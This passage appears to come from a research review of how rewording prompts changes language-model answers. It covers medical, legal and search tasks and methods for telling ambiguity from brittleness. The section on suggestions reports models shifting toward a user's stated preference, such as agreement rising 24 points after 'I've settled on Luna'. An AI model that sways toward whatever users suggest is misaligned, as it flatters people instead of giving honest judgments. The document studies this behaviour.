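Li and colleagues found that a suggestion shifted models' choices much more than careful rewording did, but only for one unusual kind of choice. Other researchers have reworded questions about medicine and law, and questions that a model answers by searching. Their results are hard to rank because the researchers measured different things and some tasks allow more answers than others.

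If a model guesses at random twice among C equally likely answers, one of which is right, the two guesses differ with probability 1 − 1/C. The chance that exactly one of them is right is given by the earlier formula, 2p(1 − p), with p = 1/C.

| Possible answers | Chance that two guesses differ | Chance that exactly one is right |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 50% | 50% |
| Four options | 75% | 37.5% |
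| 100 answers | 99% | 2% |

When the model guesses every time, the yes-or-no test is the steadiest of the three if researchers count changed answers, but the least steady if they count changes between right and wrong. The form of a question also affects accuracy. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, gave five models reasoning tasks as multiple-choice, true-or-false and written-answer questions, and found significant differences between the question types.

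### Medical questions

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, tested models on multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tissue. The models were SlideChat, which was designed for this work, the general models Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, and a text-only Qwen3. Rewording the questions changed 8 to 23 percent of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy. When the researchers also changed the introductory sentence, 25 percent of the answers changed.

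The researchers argue that this instability makes such systems unsuitable for clinical use, where the same case must always get the same diagnosis. But they don't report how often the answers changed when they repeated the identical question, or describe how they wrote and checked the rewordings. *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* (Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models typically gave consistent answers to only 50 to 85 percent of questions when identical prompts from a general test and a medical one were repeated. Medium-sized models seemed much more consistent. The two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is loose, but many of the pathology answers could have changed even without rewording.

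SlideChat gave the steadiest answers of the four models, but good use of the slides wasn't the reason. It answered 74.8 percent of one set of questions correctly with the slide and 74.4 percent without it. The language model it was built on scored only 43.5 percent without the slide, so SlideChat had probably learned patterns in the questions and answers during its medical training. A model that relies on such patterns can answer consistently without using the patient's slide.

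In Alkaeed's results for text questions from MedMCQA, a collection of medical exam questions, GPT-3.5's share of valid replies fell from 99.2 percent to 96.1 percent after word changes and to 94.2 percent after changes of structure. These figures are weak evidence about the size of the effect, because it is unclear what they measure. The paper defines a valid reply separately from a correct one, yet its printed example counts a wrong diagnosis as invalid, and its conclusion describes similar figures as accuracy. It also gives scores of about 97 percent for following instructions to ClinicalBERT and BioBERT, which are built to analyse text, not to write replies.

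Alkaeed also summarises a 2024 study by Bolton and colleagues, in which most models kept nearly the same scores on reworded clinical questions. Adding distracting sentences had a larger effect, reducing performance by 20 percent for a Llama 2 model and 38 percent for Mistral.

### People who consult a chatbot

People sometimes cite a randomised trial in the journal *Nature Medicine* as evidence that small changes in wording alter medical advice. According to CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, more than 1,200 British participants received a detailed medical scenario and asked a chatbot what to do. The participants identified the condition about 34 percent of the time, while the chatbots identified it 94 percent of the time when the researchers entered the full scenario themselves.

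That gap is mostly not an effect of rewording. About half of the mistakes seemed to happen because participants left out symptoms or gave too little information. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but not exactly where they were or how often they came, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. With those details, it would probably have suggested gallstones, the right answer.

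In another case, closer to rewording, two participants had the same scenario, with a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One was told that the problem was minor and the other was told to go to the emergency room. CNA reports only that they described the problem a little differently, which doesn't establish that their messages were equivalent. The lead researcher, Andrew Bean, commented that "very, very small words make very big differences". In medicine, such a word can change the symptoms described. A headache that came on suddenly may mean bleeding around the brain, so a message that leaves out "suddenly" omits a possible warning sign. The same message, run twice, might also have produced different advice.

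The trial is good evidence that people have trouble telling chatbots what matters, and that chatbots often fail to ask. It provides little evidence about equivalent rewordings. OpenAI has also withdrawn the model tested and says its newer models ask follow-up questions about six times as often.

### Systems that search before answering

In the two search systems that Jang and colleagues tested, rewording a question can affect whether the system searches, which search terms it uses and how the model reads the results. One system starts a search when the model's token probabilities indicate uncertainty. In the other, the model generates search requests as it writes. GPT-5-mini rewrote each question in several ways, and 12 volunteers freely rewrote some of the questions. The table shows how Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy changed, averaged over six sets of questions.

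| Version | Example or description | Search on doubt (points) | Search on request (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal | "Yo, quick one — who's the kid of the director" | −3.5 | +1.5 |
| Hard to read | "By whom is the progeny of the director" | −1.7 | +1.8 |
| Statement | "I want to know who is the child" | −1.3 | +1.3 |
| Command | "Name the child of the director" | −2.4 | +2.6 |
| Volunteers' rewriting | Free, usually shorter | −10.4 | −4.5 |
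| Spelling errors (for comparison) | "Who is ght childer" | −9.5 | −3.5 |

The machine rewordings made little difference on average, and in the second system they raised accuracy slightly. Some individual effects were much larger. When the system searched in response to model uncertainty, informal versions lowered accuracy by 11.7 points on one set of questions that need several facts, but raised it by 2.9 points on a set of ordinary search queries.

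The volunteers' versions did about as much harm as spelling errors. But the volunteers weren't typical users, so this doesn't show that real users' wording is harder for models than machine wording. They were graduate students and researchers in language technology or related fields, and they saw the right answer before they wrote. One printed version begins "Who was born first director of", which is hard for a person to follow. The volunteers also rewrote only a fifth as many questions as the machine did, so some of the gap between their versions and the machine's may come from which questions they received.

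Searching in several steps can amplify a small difference in wording. When QwQ-32B was asked which of two films had the older director, its first two searches were almost the same for the original question and a volunteer's rewording. By the fourth search, the reworded version had it looking for a Korean director of *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, an Ethiopian film. Across the volunteers' questions, the less similar the searches were to the original ones, the more the retrieved documents differed (a correlation of −0.75). Failing to find the right documents was much more weakly linked to losing accuracy, with a correlation of magnitude 0.20.

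Shorter versions of a prompt tended to produce less similar searches. Search similarity had a correlation of 0.29 with a version's length and −0.15 with how improbable its wording was under the model. Missing detail may therefore matter more than unfamiliar phrasing, though both relationships are weak.

The effect also varied with the model and the test. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 27.0 to 14.6 percent on the volunteers' versions of one set of questions, but only from 17.0 to 16.0 percent on SQuAD. For up to 55 percent of questions, at least one of two volunteer versions changed QwQ-32B's decision about whether to search.

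### Legal interpretation

American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a word in a law or contract. In a dispute over whether insurance for "landscaping" covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline, the federal judge Kevin Newsom asked language models what the word meant. Answers that depend on phrasing would be a serious problem here, because a lawyer could keep rewording the prompt until the model gave the desired reading.

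*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models, ranging from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B, on 138 insurance disputes, with nine wordings of the question. The simplest asked whether the policyholder was covered. Others asked whether the policyholder was not covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that the policyholder was or wasn't covered, or which of two lettered options was right. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model's answer was that the policyholder was covered under at least one wording and not covered under another.

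A model that ignored the dispute would also produce that total. If it always answered "yes" and always chose option A, five of the nine forms would count as "covered" and four as "not covered". The smallest instruction-tuned Llama split its verdicts five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes, and it gave the same verdict in every dispute when asked the simplest question. GPT-4 was more consistent. Seven or eight of its nine verdicts agreed on 120 disputes, and all nine agreed on another five.

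Few of the nine forms are plain rewordings. The closest pair asks "is John covered by the insurance" and whether the model agrees with the statement that he is. The published counts don't give the disagreement between these two directly, but they do limit it. For each model and dispute, every form gives either the majority verdict or the minority one, so two forms disagree exactly when one of them is in the minority. If a and b are the numbers of minority verdicts under the two forms, then

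$$|a-b| \le \text{disagreements} \le a+b$$

The models gave the minority verdict 188 times when asked the simple question and 501 times when asked the agreement question. Their answers to the two questions therefore differed in between 313 and 689 combinations, or 15 to 33 percent of the total. When asked whether they disagreed with the statement, the models gave the minority verdict 61 percent of the time. Such questions confuse people too, but the people in the comparison study answered only a direct question, so there is no human rate to compare with the models'.

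GPT-4's answers to the simplest question matched people's judgements best, accounting for 60 percent of the variation in how many people considered the policyholder covered. Under one other form of the question, the instruction-tuned Llama-70B's verdicts moved in the opposite direction from people's. A separate study by the legal scholar Jonathan Choi, which Purushothama and colleagues summarise, covered far fewer disputes but far more wordings, using 2,000 machine-made rewordings of each of five legal scenarios. It also found considerable sensitivity to wording.

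### Synonyms, antonyms and suggestions

Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, compared kinds of rewording on yes-or-no questions. They replaced words with synonyms or antonyms, added phrases that seek agreement, and strengthened those phrases. Many models said "yes" more often when the question included a phrase seeking agreement, and models were especially likely to answer inconsistently when words were replaced with antonyms.

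The results for different kinds of rewording can't be compared directly, because a synonym should leave the answer unchanged and an antonym should reverse it. If a model answers some questions "yes" out of habit and the rest correctly, synonyms will produce no contradictions, but antonyms will produce one on every question it answers out of habit. A model may also be right to say "no" to both antonyms, since a lake, for example, can be neither deep nor shallow.

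*When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) gives an example of a model judge that approved both a statement and its negation, which is hard to defend. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), by contrast, found a bias towards "no" when it reworded a choice between two options as a yes-or-no question and as questions about agreement and disagreement.

An agreement-seeking phrase adds a suggestion, so it is not an equivalent rewording. In the largest test of such phrases, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) gave 106 models 20 personal decisions with no right answer, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. He asked about both options so that a model's preference for one would cancel out. The table shows how often, on average, the models agreed with the suggestion.

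| Neutral question | Neutral | Ending in "right?" | Ending in "maybe?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Luna the better choice? | 48% | 41% | 68% |
| The same, with both names given first | 31% | 29% | 59% |
| Should I go with Luna? | 71% | 54% | 75% |

Adding "right?" lowered agreement on average, although many of the models Takayama and colleagues tested said "yes" more often to such phrases. The models' ages may explain part of the difference. Compared with a neutral question about whether Luna was the better choice, adding "right?" raised agreement by 4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and lowered it by 28 in GPT-6.1 Sol. Most other model families showed the same shift between older and newer models, but DeepSeek's did not. Some of the older models' agreement was just a tendency to say "yes", since much of it disappeared when Parikh replaced "yes" and "no" with letters.

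The newer models still followed some suggestions. When the prompt said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 points on average and went up in 105 of the 106 models. The models responded very differently to "right?", even though it reveals the same preference. Replacing "right?" with "correct?" had much the same effect, with a correlation of 0.89 between models' responses to the two words.

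The neutral wording also matters. "Should I go with Luna?" got 23 points more agreement than "Is Luna the better choice?", which makes sense because two names can both be good enough but can't both be better. Compared with "Should I go with Luna?", the wording with "right?" significantly lowered agreement in 81 models and raised it in none. A study that used only one baseline would have been misleading about the size of the effect and, for some models, its direction.

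When a model rewrites a prompt, it can introduce differences unrelated to the kind of rewording being tested. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) gives the example of a survey question that is incomplete without its answer options. When the prompt left out the options, GPT-5.6 Sol misread the question and wrote five versions that respondents could not answer with those options. When the prompt included them, all five versions kept the intended question. If synonyms and changes of structure come from different writers, or from prompts that give the writer different information, a comparison between them may reflect those differences instead of the type of rewording.

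### What predicts a flip

A task may produce many flips because models are less sure of their answers to it. Suppose that, under greedy decoding, a model gives its preferred answer a probability p₁ and the next best p₂. The margin between them is m = ln(p₁/p₂). If a rewording changes the margin by a random amount that averages zero, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of σ, the chance that the runner-up overtakes is

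$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With σ = 1, an answer that leads by 55 to 45 percent flips 42 percent of the time, and one that leads by 95 to 5 percent flips 0.2 percent of the time. A test with many near-ties would therefore show many more flips than a test with few, even if rewording disturbed the model equally on both. Having more plausible answers would also increase flips, since any of them could replace the leading answer.

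The evidence suggests that a model's confidence partly explains how much its answers change when a prompt is reworded. Zhuo and colleagues (2024), cited by Alkaeed, developed ProSA, a method that measures how much a model's replies to the same item vary between prompts. They found that answers varied less when the model was more confident, when it was larger, and when the prompt included worked examples. Thakur and colleagues also found fewer losses among confident answers, but still too many for confidence to be the whole explanation.

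Confidence is also difficult to compare between models. Purushothama and colleagues found that GPT-4's probability for "covered" ranged from 0 to 1 across the disputes, while Ministral-8B's ranged only from about 0.2 to 0.6. A probability of 0.6 is therefore at the top of Ministral's range but near the middle of GPT-4's. Measuring confidence by rerunning the same prompt and counting how often an answer recurs avoids this problem. It also works for models whose probabilities are hidden, but it takes many more runs.

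Difficulty is hard to separate from confidence because models tend to be less sure of hard questions. In a rough comparison from Faghih and colleagues' results, replacing GPT-4.1 with the weaker Llama-3-8B on school arithmetic raised the share of changed verdicts about as much as moving GPT-4.1 from arithmetic to obscure facts. The type of task is therefore a poor guide unless one also knows how well the model does on it. To test whether task type itself matters, researchers could compare questions from two tasks on which a model has the same margin and the same number of possible answers, reworded in the same way.

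The table shows results for different tasks and rewordings. The order of the rows is not a ranking because the measures differ too much.

| Task and change | Measure | Effect | Models released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology questions, reworded | Answers that changed | 8–23% | 2024–2025 |
| Questions answered with a search, rewritten by volunteers | Change in Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy | −4.5 or −10.4 points | 2024 |
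| Decision whether to search, same volunteers | Questions where QwQ-32B's decision changed | Up to 55% | 2025 |
| Insurance disputes, "is he covered" and "do you agree" | Verdicts that differed | 15–33% | 2019–2024 |
| Personal decisions, "right?" added | Change in agreement | −1.4 to −17.0 points | 2022–2026 |
| Personal decisions, a stated preference added | Change in agreement | +24 points | 2022–2026 |

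## Telling ambiguity from brittleness

A near-tie between two answers can arise because the question is ambiguous or because the model is unsure of the answer to a clear one. The flip rate can be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher can clarify the question, check each answer against the possible readings, or ask people and other models the same question.

### A film and a train

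Suppose a film premiered at a festival in September 2019 and opened in cinemas in February 2020. A model answers February 2020 when a user asks when the film came out, and September 2019 when the user asks when it first appeared. The same model answers 150 km when a user asks how far a train goes in two and a half hours at 60 km per hour, but 120 km when the user asks what distance it covers. The table shows what a researcher should find if the film question is ambiguous and the model is brittle on the train question.

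| Check | Film | Train |
|---|---|---|
| Spell out the intended reading | The flip disappears | There is no other reading to exclude, so the flip should remain |
| Look for a reading that makes each answer right | Each date is right under one reading | No reading gives 120 km |
| Ask independent readers | Some give one date and some the other | Nearly everyone gives 150 km |
| Try the same rewording on other models | Many of them flip | Few flip, and each model has its own weak spots |

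None of these checks is decisive. Adding "in cinemas" to the film question changes its wording as well as its meaning, and the new wording might stop the answer from changing for some unrelated reason. A useful control is to add a detail that doesn't indicate which date is meant, such as the director's name. If that also stops the answer from changing, the two readings were probably not the cause. The answer can also keep changing after the question is clarified because the model doesn't know one of the dates.

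It can be hard to tell whether a question allows a reading that would make a given answer right. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023) give an example from GSM8K in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*. On holiday, John spends 6 hours boating, half as long swimming and 6 hours watching shows. The next sentence is "This was 30% of the time he spent", and the task is to work out how long he spent sightseeing, which took 40% of his time. If "this" covers all three activities, they took 15 hours out of 50, and the sightseeing took 20. If it covers only the shows, the total is 20 hours and the sightseeing took 8.

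Hou and colleagues treat the problem as ambiguous. The answer key uses the wider reading, and the narrower one doesn't work because the four activities would add up to 23 hours out of 20. A model that answers 8 has made a mistake, even though the reading it chose is tempting. Human readers might well split between 8 and 20 too, but that wouldn't prove that both answers are acceptable.

Agreement among readers can also mislead, because people who have never heard of the festival will all give the cinema date. Researchers can't rely on people to point out an ambiguity either. According to *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), people seldom asked for clarification when the language was ambiguous, and in most such cases the speaker seemed to have left it ambiguous to save effort.

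To compare models, researchers need to know how many shared flips to expect by chance. If two models each flip on 10 percent of rewordings independently, they will both flip on 1 percent. If they both flip on 6 percent, something about those items probably affects both models, but it could be a faulty rewording or an obscure fact instead of an ambiguity. Models that all change their answers from February 2020 to September 2019 are probably responding to the question, while models that change to several different dates are probably guessing.

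Cao and colleagues found that the worst wordings of a request were mostly specific to one model. Overlap across all their models was below 0.2, where 1 is complete overlap. This suggests that the cause lies more in the models than in the requests. But chance could explain some of the low overlap, as with their rankings of wordings, and so could differences in the information the models have learned. For example, a model that has learned only a film's cinema date can't switch to its festival date.

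### Splitting uncertainty with clarifications

Hou and colleagues made the first check into a measurement. Their method has four steps:

1. A model writes several clarifications of the question. If the question is who is president of "this country", one clarification might specify the United States.
2. The model under test, GPT-3.5 Turbo, answers each clarified question repeatedly. The researchers used ten samples at a temperature of 0.5.
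3. A model groups the answers that mean the same thing.
4. The researchers compare the variety of all the answers together with the average variety under a single clarification.

If Y is the answer, C the clarification and H entropy, then

$$H(Y) = I(Y;C) + \text{mean of } H(Y \mid C=c)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty. I(Y;C) measures how much the answer depends on the clarification, and Hou and colleagues attribute this part to ambiguity. The last term is the uncertainty that remains once the question is clear.

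Suppose the model always gives February 2020 when the question specifies cinemas and September 2019 when it specifies the festival. With equal numbers of the two versions, the total is 1 bit, and all of it counts as ambiguity. If the model gives 150 km and 120 km equally often under every version of the train question, the total is also 1 bit, but none of it counts as ambiguity.

The researchers then tested whether the ambiguity part could pick out ambiguous items. The table gives the chance, in percent, that an ambiguous item scores higher than a clear one, so guessing would give 50. The 200 questions come from AmbigQA. ChatGPT helped to write the instructions, one of which is to arrange objects in ascending order, without specifying whether by size, weight or price.

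| Score | Questions | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty, without clarifications | 54.9 | 66.0 |
| Ambiguity part, clarifications from a model | 71.7 | 81.3 |
| Ambiguity part, clarifications from the dataset | 89.8 | 96.7 |

Total uncertainty was almost useless for finding ambiguous questions, so splitting it clearly helped. The last row is best read as an upper limit, because the dataset's lists of readings also determine which items count as ambiguous. In another test, Hou and colleagues ran the clarified items through clarification again, and the ambiguity part was much smaller. We would expect this if the first round had settled the reading, but they used the same prompt in both rounds, so a reading missed in the first could easily be missed again.

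The method has a more serious problem when the clarifications are only rewordings. For GSM8K, Hou and colleagues asked a model to paraphrase each problem to make it easier to understand, and used the paraphrases as clarifications. If a brittle model answered 150 km under one phrasing and 120 km under another, the question would get a high ambiguity score even though it has only one reading.

To avoid this, a researcher could write each reading R in several wordings W and run each wording several times. The uncertainty then has three parts:

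$$H(Y) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;W\mid R) + H(Y\mid R,W)$$

These parts correspond to ambiguity, brittleness and repeat variation. The train question has only one reading, so its ambiguity part is zero however the model behaves. The split still depends on someone supplying a complete and correct list of readings.

### Ambiguity and instability in newer models

Ziletti and D'Ambrosi (2026) drew a similar distinction in *Disentangling Ambiguity from Instability in Large Language Models*, for systems that turn questions about medical records into database queries. For example, "How many patients over 18 have atopic dermatitis?" could refer to a patient's age now or at diagnosis, and the user may not notice that the two interpretations give different counts.

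Before trying the method on medical queries, they tested it on 300 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, using two or three of the annotators' readings for each. Five models answered every reading three times at a temperature of 1. Another model rated how similar the readings were to each other, and how similar the answers were. The researchers then removed the part of the similarity between answers that the readings could account for:

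$$S = W_{RR} - W_{RI}\,(W_{II}+\epsilon I)^{-1}\,W_{IR}$$

Here W_II contains the similarities between readings, W_RR contains the similarities between answers, and W_RI and W_IR show which answer came from which reading. The small number ε keeps the calculation stable. The instability score is the entropy of what is left.

Among questions whose answers varied a lot overall, accuracy was 56.6 percent when the instability score was low and 21.1 percent when it was high. Some of this gap is inevitable, since different answers to one reading can't all be right. The gap ranged from 60 points for Kimi K2 to 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Claude, the score was little better than guessing at predicting which questions the model would fail.

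Separating ambiguity from instability helps in choosing a remedy. If the readings of a query differ but the answers to each are steady, the system should ask the user what they meant. If the readings are alike but the answers vary, a person should check the query. In the medical test, the quarter of queries that scored high on both measures contained 51 percent of the errors. However, each reading had only one wording, so the instability score measures how much answers vary when the same prompt is repeated, not whether they change when it is reworded.

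### Recovering the readings a model knows

*What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov et al., 2026) distinguishes the readings a question has from those a particular model can answer. A question about who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book* has one answer for the 1967 film and another for the 2016 film. A model that can answer for only one of the films has only one answer to give, but the question is still ambiguous.

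Their method, CircleClar, looks for the answers available to the model. It prompts the model several times to list every plausible answer. For each candidate, the model writes a clarified question that should have that answer, then answers the clarified question several times. CircleClar keeps the candidate if it is the most frequent of these answers and comes up often enough. For the film, the candidate September 2019 might lead to a question about the first festival showing, which the model should then answer with the same date.

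The results depended on the model. The researchers compared the recovered answers with those the model could give when it saw the annotators' clarifications, using an F1 score that penalises both missing and extra answers. On 1,000 ambiguous questions, Qwen3-30B scored 24.5 when asked once for all plausible answers and 46.3 with CircleClar. GPT-5.5 improved only from 46.9 to 49.3, and with CircleClar it recovered exactly the right set for 19.9 percent of the questions. Faults in the annotations probably lowered these figures, because most scores were higher on 100 questions the researchers had checked and corrected.

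A model can pass this test with a wrong answer. If it assigns a very high probability to October as the month of the festival, it will return to October every time. It can also pass by changing the question. Starting from 120 km, a model could write a question about a train journey of two hours and answer it correctly, although the original journey lasted two and a half. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a clarification could in theory have an unrelated meaning, but report that this did not happen in practice. For a brittle model, someone should still check that the clarification adds to the question without altering it.

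### Sensitivity to wording after clarification

The methods so far measure uncertainty, but they don't test whether clarifying a prompt makes it less sensitive to rewording. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by comparing ten minimal prompts, which gave no instruction, with ten that named the task and the possible labels.

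For LLaMA-3.1-8B without instruction tuning, the standard deviation of accuracy on MMLU fell from 14.4 points with the minimal prompts to 0.6 with the fuller ones, and average accuracy rose from 43.6 to 57.0 percent. On film reviews, the deviation fell from 7.3 to 4.3 points for the same model but rose from 5.1 to 11.9 for LLaMA-3.2-3B, so clarifying the task did not always help.

The large drop on MMLU is what we would expect if missing information caused the sensitivity. A simpler possible explanation is that the fuller prompts were more alike, which by itself would reduce the deviation. They may have been more alike because the researchers had GPT-4o write more prompts from examples when they could not find ten sufficiently different ones, which happened mostly with the fuller kind.

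A prompt may have been ambiguous even if the model remains sensitive to rewording after the prompt is clarified. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models met unstated requirements 41.1 percent of the time, and that prompts with missing requirements were twice as likely to do worse when the model or wording changed. Stating every requirement did not reliably solve the problem, because models can't follow every instruction at once and some requirements conflict.

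The test is less useful for factual questions when the model doesn't know the answers. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 575 ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, along with 2,460 versions that each spelled out one reading. GPT-4.1 answered 55.0 percent of the spelled-out versions correctly, but got every version right for only 21.4 percent of the ambiguous questions. For the rest, a researcher who spelled out every reading would still see wrong answers and could mistake missing knowledge for brittleness.

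### Answering only when answers repeat

A system may not need to know why it is unsure if it only has to decide whether to answer. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, distinguish uncertainty about what a question means from uncertainty about its answer. For a question q with possible meanings d, the chance of answer a combines the two:

$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_d P(a\mid d)\,P(d\mid q)$$

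In tests with ambiguous questions, Google's PaLM first wrote out an interpretation of each question it classified as needing one, then answered. The researchers took its greedy answer and counted how many of ten sampled answers matched it. They compared this count with the model's own probability as ways to rank answers by reliability. The table shows the largest share of questions each system could answer while getting at least 80 percent of its answers right. Flan-PaLM is an instruction-tuned version of PaLM.

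| Model | Questions | Ranked by probability | Ranked by repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | Clear only | 44.2% | 45.4% |
| PaLM | Clear and ambiguous | 17.4% | 26.2% |
| Flan-PaLM | Clear only | 70.7% | 71.2% |
| Flan-PaLM | Clear and ambiguous | 27.3% | 52.9% |

Repetition nearly doubled the share of questions Flan-PaLM could answer when some were ambiguous, but made little difference when the questions were clear. An answer counted as right if it was right under any of the question's readings.

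The count doesn't separate ambiguity from brittleness, though. A model whose answers are split between two release dates would have a low count, as would one whose answers are split between 150 and 120 km, and the system would decline to answer either question. When Cole and colleagues used such scores to predict which questions were ambiguous, the best score was right 58 percent of the time, while labelling every question ambiguous would have been right 53 percent of the time. They suggest that nearly all questions are somewhat ambiguous out of context. For example, "Where is the world cup going to be?" usually asks for the host country, but a fan who lives there may want to know the cities. All the tests used one family of models, now several years old.

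### Patterns inside the model

Researchers can also look for signs of instability that don't show in the answers. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, measured how combinations of words in a multiple-choice question contribute to the score of the right answer. They hid every possible subset of the chosen words and recorded the score v, the log-odds of the right answer, each time. The effect of a set of words S, beyond what its smaller subsets contribute, is

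$$I_S = \sum_{S'\subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(S')$$

For two words, this is the score with both visible, minus the scores with only one visible, plus the score with neither. "Green hand", for example, can mean a beginner, which neither word means by itself. Qin and colleagues call such effects interactions. They scaled the effects so that the largest had size 1, and kept those above 0.1 under at least one of two prompt templates. If an effect is I under one template and I′ under the other, its sensitivity is

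$$\frac{2\,|I-I'|}{|I|+|I'|}$$

The average can be anywhere from 0, when nothing changes, to 2. Across 50 open models, it ranged from 1.27 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.75 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. Even 1.27 is large, since an effect that grows from 0.2 to 0.9 scores about that much. In the examples the researchers plotted, 60 to 80 percent of the main effects reversed direction, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the model's answer stayed the same. Larger models, instruction-tuned models and prompts with worked examples had lower scores.

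These changes don't show that the model made an error. A person can find the train's distance by multiplying 60 by 2.5, or by adding 120 and 30, and both methods are sound. The formula also gives the same score of 2 when a weak effect disappears as when a strong one reverses. And the effects come from questions with words missing, which a model rarely has to answer in normal use.

The main experiments changed only details of the template, such as capital letters and separators. Qin and colleagues also tested paraphrases, and the same factors lowered sensitivity there. But the measure assumes one right answer, so it can't show whether a question has two. If "first appeared" favours the festival date, the words should have different effects under that wording. The measure would be more informative here if researchers compared ambiguous questions with clarified versions.

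Pecher and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the right label from a model's internal state. Vague prompts had only a marginal effect on these states, and the problems emerged mainly in the final layers. A model may hold the information it needs and still fail to turn it into the right output. This is consistent with the idea that some flips are failures to express an answer, but it can't show which reading of an ambiguous question the model used.

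### When the wording chooses the reading

The film question may show both ambiguity and brittleness. Both dates are right, but the model gives only one, and which one depends on the phrasing. A user who doesn't know about the festival showing can't tell that another wording would have produced a different date.

Su and Cardie's results suggest that this was normal for the models they tested, which were mostly from 2023 and 2024. Without retrieved documents, the models asked for clarification on 0.2 to 4.9 percent of the ambiguous questions. One such question was when *MasterChef Junior* starts in 2018, which depends on the country. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more often when the question was clear (5.4 percent).

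The researchers conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it. The recognition was weak, though. When asked directly, GPT-4.1 called 75.5 percent of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 51.8 percent of the clear ones. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* found that reasoning models were more likely to ask for clarification, so newer models may do better.

A model can also settle on one reading of an ambiguous prompt so firmly that repeated runs don't reveal the ambiguity. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes a test with programming tasks whose descriptions left out necessary details. For 50.3 to 73.0 percent of these tasks in one benchmark, depending on the model and the version of the tasks, all ten sampled programs behaved alike. Steady answers therefore don't show that a request is clear, and a rewording might still move the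 model to another reading.

Researchers can judge whether a changed answer reflects ambiguity or brittleness by comparing the model's answers with how people read the two wordings. Suppose that 20 percent of readers take "came out" to mean the festival showing and 70 percent take "first appeared" that way. If a model gives the festival date in 10 percent of runs under the first wording and 80 percent under the second, its shift reflects a difference in how people read the wordings. If the readers' shares were 45 and 50 percent and the model's were 5 and 95, the model would be brittle in its choice of reading, even though neither date is wrong. This comparison requires running the model with sampling switched on.
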